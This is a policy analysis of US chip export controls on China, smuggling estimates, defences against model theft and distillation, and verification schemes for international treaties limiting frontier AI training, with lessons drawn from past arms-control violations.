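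Rules on testing or labelling AI products could spread as the privacy rules did, because companies must follow them to sell to European or American customers. A foreign developer has no such commercial reason to comply with a limit on how fast a laboratory may train its next model, and a military laboratory has no customers to lose.

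## Keeping chips and models from state programmes outside the rules

A military laboratory may have no customers to lose, but it still depends on suppliers. To train a frontier model, it needs enough electricity and tens of thousands of advanced chips, or the machines to make them. It may also want to copy other developers' models. A government that controls one of these inputs can slow the laboratory without its consent by regulating the companies that supply the input.

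Electricity gives foreign governments little leverage over China. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that argues for tighter controls, counts abundant and cheap energy among China's strengths. Chips give foreign governments much more leverage, because a few companies in a few countries dominate most steps of production.

### The chip supply chain

An AI chip starts as a design, usually by an American company. A factory prints the design onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project the pattern using light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. The resulting processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory, and another company builds them into servers.

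| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (United States) | Huawei |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | No EUV machine on sale |
| Other chip-making machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
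| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | CXMT |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro (United States); Foxconn (Taiwan) | Huawei, Inspur |

A shortage at one step in chipmaking limits everything after it. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it makes Huawei's chips with older ones. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, this has left SMIC stuck at "7 nanometres", a generation of manufacturing that TSMC brought into volume production in 2018. Many of SMIC's chips are also faulty. Even when Huawei has working processors, a lack of memory can stop it from finishing its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*.

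### Whom an export licence binds

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip from the United States to China must first apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. For the most powerful chips, officials refuse by default. A company that ships without a licence risks large fines, and its staff risk prison.

American licensing requirements still apply to a chip after it has been exported. A dealer who sends it on from Malaysia to China needs a licence, and a sale between two Malaysian companies can need one too. The United States also claims authority over many foreign products that depend on American technology, which lets it limit what TSMC makes in Taiwan for Chinese customers.

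The law mainly constrains suppliers. A Chinese company that moves restricted servers itself may break American law, but American officials can't easily punish it in China. They can punish a server maker or data-centre owner that depends on American banks and customers. But liability often depends on what the supplier knew about the final user, and a convincing shell company can hide that user from an honest supplier.

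### American controls from 2022 to 2026

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (US Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and some of the machines for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell just within the limits. Epoch AI lists the A800 and H800, which US officials banned in October 2023, and the H20, which they banned in April 2025. They reversed that decision on the H20 in the summer.

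BIS extended the controls to HBM in December 2024. It also restricted more chip-making equipment and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A month later, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce.

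In January 2026 the government loosened the controls and began to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal (BIS, 2026). The text in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. A House committee found that officials had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters report listed by CFR.

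Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to import, because the controls covered selling a chip but not using it remotely. In May, Anthropic cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

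"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed (in trillions of operations a second) by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would need about ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in the American state laws. A customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among data centres that share resources over a network, because the rule counts their chips together.

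### The computing gap

Estimates of 2026 output from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, range from under 1% to 4% of its American competitors' output. CFR compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's and made generous assumptions about Huawei, including that it would produce two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power still came to only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites the Institute for Progress, which estimated that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total.

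Epoch AI based its forecast on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Chinese factories could make and how much computing power Huawei could get from each gigabyte. It expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving Nvidia about 100 times as much computing power overall. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

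The more optimistic forecasts for China measure different things from Epoch AI's estimate, which depends on how many high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips China can make. In 2025, SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip market, forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could make tens of millions of AI processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But AI processors are useless without memory. *Escape Velocity*, from the consultancy Futurum, puts China only one generation behind in HBM. That may be true of the best Chinese memory chip, but it doesn't show how many China can make.

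China's overall gap in computing power is smaller, because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Anthropic cites a study that estimates that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Even so, a state programme doesn't need to match a whole country's computing power. It needs enough for one model, and Beijing could take chips away from companies to provide it. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had computing power equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025. With the same assumption about useful speed, training would take this long:

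| Share of China's chips | Equivalent H100s | Training run of 10^26 FLOP | Training run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 5 months | 4 years |
| 5% | 100,000 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 25% | 500,000 | 6 days | 2 months |

These times are optimistic, because the chips belong to many owners, and distant or mismatched chips are hard to use together. The programme would also need computing power for experiments and running the finished model. Still, chip controls evidently can't stop a determined Chinese government from training a model above the legal threshold. They can make it give up more of its other AI work to do so, and they limit how many copies of the model it can run.

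### How many chips get through

Analysts estimate chip smuggling from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative reporting to count chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s that reached China illegally by the end of 2025. It then allowed for undetected smuggling and estimated with 90% confidence that the true total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's "H100-equivalent" is its peak speed divided by an H100's, so the measure ignores differences in memory.

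The documented chips alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. That implies a legal supply equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, so smuggled chips made up between a fifth and well over half of the total. An earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, covered only 2024. It used known cases in a probabilistic model to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, with a median of about 140,000.

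Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), uses similar mismatches to estimate at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests AI hardware. SemiAnalysis also says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which would be about a million chips if each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this figure to subscribers and doesn't publish all of it.

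US government decisions may matter as much as smuggling. Officials approved the sale of 900,000 chips to China. If all of them were H200s, which have the same peak speed as the H100, and Nvidia had delivered them all, they would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

### The effect on Chinese developers

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the gap grew to a year and each release brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its current speed, and a leader at full speed would gain six months on it every year.

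This is a company's forecast, passed on by the newspaper's unnamed sources, so it is much weaker evidence than a measured delay. It also assumes a complete cut-off, while the November rule allows licensed use and small amounts of unlicensed use. But it fits an accusation that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made in July. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot didn't respond to a request for comment.

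Zhipu is already late with GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters that it planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size but which the company says performs like a model with two to three trillion parameters. If so, Zhipu has partly overcome the shortage.

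### The bills before Congress

On 3 December 2026, a Senate committee chairman gave the last approval needed to attach three chip export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes what each bill would do.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips at the level of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also target remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act covers chip-making machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones, and ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Restricting servicing can be effective because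 these machines need constant maintenance, so a factory can lose output even if it bought all its machines before the ban.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. One method times a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so

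maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer proves little, because the network may be busy. The check also can't identify the user, so a chip in Malaysia could pass while a laboratory in Beijing uses it remotely. Location checks therefore help against smuggling, but enforcing the remote-access rule depends on data centres knowing their customers.

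Some researchers want hardware that enforces limits as well as reporting. A chip might stop working unless it received a new signed code every month, or it might block connections to thousands of other chips for a large training run. Governments might use similar hardware to check compliance with a treaty. A state laboratory could take chips apart to get around these limits, so the hardware would have to withstand expert tampering. Hackers might also use it against legitimate owners. Foreign buyers would have good reason to distrust it, and in 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip.

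### Protecting weights and outputs

Chip controls can't stop a state programme from stealing a finished model. The abandoned 2025 framework would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS formally removed that control in November 2026. It would have affected companies that wanted to host their models abroad, but thieves would have ignored it, so security matters more for preventing theft.

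One defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. A large model may take up 1.5 terabytes, while an answer to a customer takes a few kilobytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 17 days to copy the model, which gives the owner time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an employee who carries out a disk, and a company with millions of customers needs a much faster connection, so it would have to separate customer traffic from everything else.

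To limit distillation, developers can verify customers' identities, block groups of accounts that send suspiciously similar requests, and give less detailed answers. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that covert distillation is illegal. It also wants companies to get help sharing information about it with one another and with the government, which would make it harder for an operator banned by one company to move to another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found that copiers are using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to make up for scarce chips.

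### Objections to the controls

Many critics expect the controls to speed up China's own chip industry. Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power before 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so each ban gives Huawei customers it would have struggled to win. Anthropic replies, correctly, that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, but the controls may still have sped up the industry. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a Chinese system that steers money to "bottleneck technologies" and pools computing power across the country like electricity in a grid. The better reply is that money can't quickly replace EUV machines. Equipment controls therefore matter more than chip bans over ten years, though chip bans matter more over the next two.

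Controls also lose force as developers learn to do more with less. Suppose the leader has R times as much computing power, and the amount needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. The follower can then afford that ability after

delay = log R ÷ log g years.

With Anthropic's figure of 11 for R, the delay is about 26 months if the requirement falls threefold a year and about 12 months if it falls tenfold. This is close to the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Anthropic argues that finding better methods takes experiments that need chips, so the side with more chips will also find more of these methods. That should help the leader only as long as its methods stay secret. The formula also describes only a delay, so a state programme would eventually reach any fixed level of danger, such as the ability to design a pathogen.

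The smuggling estimates show that leaks through other countries are a serious problem, but the controls still have value because smuggled chips cost more, arrive unpredictably and come without the manufacturer's support. There is also a gap within the United States, where Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres and use them from abroad.

### Anthropic and its critics

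Anthropic would profit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Nvidia would profit from selling them more, and it spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier export bill, according to the senator behind the bill. Readers don't have to rely on Anthropic for the size of the computing gap, because CFR and Epoch AI, which sell neither chips nor frontier models, reach similar conclusions.

Anthropic's claim that a larger lead makes cooperation on safety easier is much weaker. It argues that China will negotiate more readily with a stronger country, but gives no example. Lizzi Lee, who, unlike Anthropic, does not sell AI models, has questioned how Beijing would view cooperation alongside chip controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing altogether, and a policy of staying two years ahead is hard to distinguish from a race.

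Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that Beijing objected to the three bills in July. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, described a further strain on relations the same month. But the later steps towards a hotline show that controls haven't prevented every agreement. Washington could even offer to relax them in return for limits that it could check. Anthropic's plan leaves little room for that because it aims to keep the lead.

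## International agreements whose observance can be checked

Chip controls can slow a state programme without its government's consent, but they don't restrain the countries that impose them. A treaty could restrain both sides. Bengio says that for a treaty to succeed, the parties need a common interest in it and each must be able to check that the others are complying.

Bengio thinks countries have a common interest in avoiding human extinction from the most dangerous AI, but that governments will act on it only if they understand the risk. Compliance is hard to check because AI is mostly software, which is easy to change and hide. He therefore focuses on high-end chips, because so few companies make them. He says developers would still have to protect finished models from theft, and he expects poorer countries to want a share of AI's benefits before they sign.

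In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments took a small step towards cooperation on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they planned to hold talks on the technology by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the deal's other part, a channel for reporting incidents. Neither part limits AI development, so inspectors would have nothing to check yet.

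### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could start by comparing the sales records of chip and server makers with the chip stocks each country declares. They would then count the chips in data centres and install cameras or seals that show whether anyone has moved the chips. Sales records would miss the many chips that smugglers have brought into China.

Large data centres are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellite images can show the power lines, substations and waste heat. Aluminium smelters need similar power lines, so inspectors would still have to visit suspicious sites to confirm what they are.

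Smaller groups of chips are harder to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge how easily governments could locate clusters of different sizes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The table lists their judgments alongside the time each cluster would need for a training run, using their optimistic assumption that each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second.

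| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Starting to be difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years | 200 years |

A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be fairly easy to police, because breaking it within four months would take about 10,000 chips. With a limit of 10^24, inspectors would have to find clusters of 100 chips.

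Inspectors could also test what a developer declares about a training run. Developers save copies of the unfinished model as training proceeds. Inspectors could pick an interval at random, repeat the training from one saved copy with the declared code and data, and see whether they get the next one. If a share f of the intervals is false and they test n, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

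1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 10% of the intervals are false, testing 30 would find at least one of the false ones 96% of the time. This assumes that inspectors always recognise a false interval when they test it, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

Staff can report things that no sensor would detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them crucial, so inspectors could interview a large share. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also notes that few people can advance frontier AI, but predicts that AI will take over much of their work. A secret project would then need fewer people, leaving inspectors with fewer potential witnesses.

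### How six layers of checks reinforce each other

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- Developers have described their large-scale AI work accurately.
- The work they describe follows the rules.
- Declared data centres aren't doing other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared data centre.

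A state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, a cheating state will hide a data centre and escape detection 70% of the time.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

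| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own work for confidential analysis | Owners may have to replace existing chips, and the parties may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, to show how much work the chips did | Technical problems remain, and inspectors need a separate trusted cluster |
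| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each government uses its own spies, satellites and intercepts | Other parties may be unable to check the findings |

Several layers can make up for each other's weaknesses. If three layers each have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden data centre and they fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.5^3, or 88%. But some layers may fail together. A government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Combining different kinds of layer is therefore better, since a power meter works even when staff are frightened, and inspectors can use an engineer's tip to decide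 where to look.

The measurements also have to be precise enough to detect a breach of the limit. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100s, and inspectors can account for 95% of their work over 90 days. The other 5% is 45,000 chip-days, or about 1.6 × 10^24 operations at the more cautious rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is enough to break a limit of 10^24 operations, but far too little to break one of 10^26.

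No company or army will accept inspections that reveal its models. Baker and colleagues suggest using secure computers that would run the inspectors' tests on a model and release only a brief result, such as pass or fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried an early version of this technology with Anthropic. But Anthropic took part willingly, and a hostile government's experts may be able to break the security of current chips.

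Some narrower agreements would need fewer checks. For example, inspectors could confirm that a particular model passed a safety test before release without proving that no secret data centre exists. Amodei considers a ban on uses such as making biological weapons the most feasible deal with China, but it would be hard to check with Baker and colleagues' methods. Those methods mainly cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and someone could ask a model for help with a pathogen using far fewer.

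### What is ready now

Physical inspections could begin at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that most other verification methods need years of research first. They are more hopeful about one type of secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. They think engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

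Progress since then seems uneven. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance in on-chip monitoring by late 2025. They still expected that developing a version able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such methods feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around both on-chip and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

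A treaty signed in 2027 would have to rely mostly on inspectors visiting data centres. Slow cables between groups of chips could make their job easier. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slow cables can make training impractical while leaving the chips useful for running existing models. Inspectors would only need to check the cables, without seeing the model or its code.

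Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could inspect certain missile sites for 13 years, and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile factory. Those inspectors could look for an object of a known size, but an AI inspector has to find out what a chip is calculating.

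### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that many policies appear in several of them. The full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is among the strictest in what it forbids. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved techniques. People could keep using older models but couldn't train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The draft would also ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, since developers could otherwise keep making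 progress below the limit.

Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a monitored facility. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If a member suspected a secret site, it could request a *challenge inspection*. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours of approval, with up to 20 of these inspections a year in any one country.

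The United States and China would run the system through a council that could later add members. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision but would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to non-members, which would give other countries a reason to join. A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. Any country that tried to build superintelligence, member or not, could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack.

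Scher and colleagues give several reasons why the treaty might fail. A country outside it might build superintelligence, or a member might do so in secret. Researchers might discover a method that needs few chips. Because existing chips would survive, a country that broke the treaty openly might build superintelligence before others could stop it. World leaders might also come to fear a secret project so much that they abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves. Above all, governments don't yet want such an agreement.

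The draft would also let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites, because both would have to approve any challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. A veto would look suspicious but still leave the other side without proof. The draft's 120-day deadline also conflicts with the researchers' own estimates, which suggest countries would need until the second year to register clusters near the 16-chip limit.

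A more serious problem is that the technology has changed. Scher and colleagues focused on training because it wasn't clear that the models of August 2025 could advance AI research much just by running. But METR's later study of Anthropic suggests that AI assistance now speeds up that research considerably. A treaty signed now might therefore have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring what models do could become much more expensive, or even impossible, as they improve.

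### Whether some countries would refuse

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring nearly every other country into the treaty. Sceptics reply that some government would refuse, hoping to gain enormous power by building superintelligence first. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that nobody gains from a technology that kills everyone, including its makers. Leaders who understood this would want the treaty in order to survive. A coalition of major powers could warn any others that it would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives.

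This answer depends on leaders being almost certain of disaster. In the supplement, Scher and colleagues concede that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Yet they also note that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, which is much closer to that gamble than to certain death. A government that accepts the experts' estimate could still see refusing as a terrible bet, but it could also decide to take the risk.

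The supplement also points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. But North Korea did build them, and building a superintelligence is itself the danger, so this example supports the sceptics at least as much as their opponents.

Bengio's two conditions also affect each other. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a pause between rival powers. In the model, cooperation can last if the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance is no greater than either country's gain from cooperating. A government that thinks the danger is small expects to gain less from the treaty, so it will tolerate less inspection. Public evidence about the danger could therefore help a treaty as much as better sensors could.

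### How a compute limit ages

If a result takes C operations today and training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C ÷ g^t.

If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, in three years. A limit of 10^25 FLOP that rules this result out today would then allow it.

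Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which covered language models up to 2023. The rate is therefore old, and developers have since moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of running models. That can't replace the threefold rate, because it measures something different, but it is a good reason to consider faster rates too.

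| Yearly improvement | Needed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 2 years |

The slowest rate might apply if a ban on research mostly worked. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the necessary computing 7.2-fold, which equals almost two years of progress at the threefold rate.

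This arithmetic is a reason to start early. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train today, and inspectors can reliably detect any run above 10^24. At the threefold rate, they could prevent its training for log 1,000 ÷ log 3, or about 6.3 years. If governments took two years to agree, only 4.3 of those years would be left. Inspectors would also have more chips to find, and developers would know more about using them efficiently. If someone had already trained a dangerous model by then, inspectors would have to look for copies of it too.

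Any fixed limit may eventually fail for the same reason. At the threefold rate, the number of chips needed for a given result falls tenfold about every 2.1 years. Each time, inspectors would have to look for clusters one row further down the table of cluster sizes, going from data centres that satellites can see to clusters that could fit in an office. If progress continued long enough, home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those or should try.

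*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which favours a pause, proposes that experts revise the limit regularly. If a new model matched an older one's test scores with less computing, they could lower the limit accordingly. The draft treaty has a quicker procedure, under which the head of its technical body can change a limit immediately for 30 days while the council decides whether to keep the change. Revising the limit keeps it up to date but doesn't help inspectors find smaller clusters.

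If countries keep improving their hardware and adding computing power during a pause, a state that cheats can catch up with the most advanced existing systems sooner, which leaves the others less time to respond. In one version of Gan's calculations, verified safety research by both countries keeps the agreement stable until about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a treaty would probably need to limit chip production as well, which the draft allows.

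Baker and colleagues think verification could give governments time to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread, though they don't expect it to hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely. The extra time would be valuable against hacking or engineered diseases, where patches and vaccines can help. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because nobody knows what an adequate defence would be.

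### Four treaties that countries broke

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. In 1992 it told inspectors it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but their samples showed it had done so several times, and American satellite images pointed to hidden waste sites. When the inspectors asked to see those sites in 1993, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002, after Washington accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but they didn't make it disarm.

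Inspectors caught North Korea early, but other governments failed to stop it in the 14 years between the first evidence and the first nuclear test. A secret AI project might need only months, and it could also be harder to detect. Plutonium samples show roughly when someone separated the material, but a chip holds no lasting trace of last year's calculations unless someone has arranged to record them.

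One famous failure doesn't show that the NPT was useless. In their 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated its effect on whether countries tried to get nuclear weapons. Countries that don't want the bomb are more likely to join, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is. After adjusting for countries' existing preferences, Fuhrmann and Lupu still found that members were significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a list of violators, although no statistical adjustment can fully separate the treaty's effect from that of alliances and American pressure.

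A similar success might not be enough for AI. Suppose ten countries could build superintelligence, and a treaty cuts each one's chance of trying from 10% to 3%. The chance that at least one tries then falls from 65% to 26%. With most weapons, that reduction would be a great achievement. But if a single attempt to build superintelligence could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, the remaining risk is enormous.

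The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. American and British teams visited some sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention.

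The Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst precedent for relying on staff to speak up. It had many employees, yet it took well over a decade for a senior insider to reveal its scale. Large AI projects are easier to detect from outside because they need special power supplies, while a germ laboratory does not and can pass for a vaccine factory. That advantage will shrink as training becomes more efficient.

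Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But inspectors then found traces of undeclared nerve agents. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase. Russia blocked an extension of the investigation, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

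Destroying 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons probably saved lives even though Syria cheated, because a smaller stockpile can kill fewer people. Removing most of a country's AI chips would similarly limit many kinds of misuse, but it would not be enough if the remaining chips could train one catastrophic model. The victims of Syria's chemical attacks also gave investigators evidence of a violation, whereas a secretly trained model might leave no such evidence until it was too late to respond.

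The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and emissions fell nearly to their earlier level within about a year.

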